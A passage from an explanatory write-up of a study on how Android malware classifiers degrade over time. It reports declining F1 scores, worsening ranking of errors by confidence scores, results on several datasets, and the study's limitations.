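One unusually bad month hardly affects the median. The slope of the detection rates in the four-month example is about −14 percentage points a month for detector A and zero for detector B. Their AUT scores do not show this difference.

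Every classifier's F1 declined at every budget and with every seed. With 400 labels a month, the average slopes ranged from −0.81 points a month for CADE to −1.61 for SecSVM. At DRMD's −0.93, a steady decline would lower F1 by about 27 points between the first and last month. Larger budgets raised F1 for almost every method but did not stop the decline, even though 400 labels covered more than a tenth of the apps on average. SecSVM is the hardened version of DREBIN from *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, so a design that made evasion harder did not protect against drift here.

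How well a score ranks errors can decline separately. Herzog and colleagues measured this as the probability that a wrong verdict is scored as less certain than a correct one from the same month, which is 0.5 for a random ranking. With 400 labels, this probability declined for 13 of the 16 scores. For DRMD, it fell from 0.74 in the first six months to 0.62 in the last six, and for DeepDrebin from 0.72 to 0.65. For HCC's score based on comparison with neighbours, it fell from 0.62 to 0.48, which is no better than chance.

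The analysts' workload also drifted, as the false-alarm rate did when developers updated a model but kept the probe fixed. Although the threshold changed every month, 13 of the 16 scores set aside fewer apps on average than planned, and the shortfall grew for 12 of those 13.

#### Results on other datasets

Herzog and colleagues ran five of the methods (DREBIN, DeepDrebin, HCC, CADE and the conformal ones) on three older datasets. The steady decline did not carry over:

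| Dataset | F1 slope, points a month | Did one method lead on both F1 and E-AURC? |
|---|---|---|
| Hypercube | −1.61 to −0.81 | At none of four budgets |
| Transcendent | −0.55 to +0.14 | At three of four |
| APIGraph | −0.01 to +0.12 | At three of four |
| AndroZoo | −0.66 to +1.87 | At none of four |

(The slopes for Hypercube are for 400 labels and the others cover all four budgets.)

On Transcendent and APIGraph, DeepDrebin or its conformal version usually had both the highest F1 and the best ranking, so the best detector can also have confidence scores that help identify its errors. Setting cases aside also worked better on the older datasets, raising F1 for DeepDrebin and all four conformal configurations on every one of them, at every budget.

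The training procedures differed between datasets, which could account for some of this. DeepDrebin, for example, was retrained from scratch every month on the older datasets but only updated with recent apps on Hypercube. DREBIN is a better test because it was retrained from scratch every month on all of them. With 400 labels, it lost 1.32 points a month on Hypercube and gained 1.21 on AndroZoo, so the data probably explains much of the difference. *Beyond the TESSERACT* offers a partial explanation for the results on the two oldest datasets. It found that new malware families steadily replaced old ones in Transcendent, but it found no clear trend of this kind in APIGraph.

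A classifier's confidence scores can become less reliable even as its detection improves. On AndroZoo with 50 labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.81 points a month, while the probability that an error looked less certain than a correct verdict fell from 0.76 to 0.46. An operator who saw only the rising F1 would not have known that the review list had become worse than a random sample for finding errors.

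The simulation is easier than real use in some ways. It assumes that analysts label every selected app correctly and immediately, and it covers natural drift but not attackers who try to make a classifier confidently wrong. A reviewer of an earlier version, whose comments the paper reprints, also objected that a poor ranking of errors does not prove that analysts' labels are wasted. Labeling an app that was classified correctly but with low confidence may improve the classifier more than labeling one of many similar errors. Herzog and colleagues now limit their claim to using confidence to set cases aside. They did not run a comparison with labeling randomly chosen apps, which would be needed to test the value of confidence for retraining.
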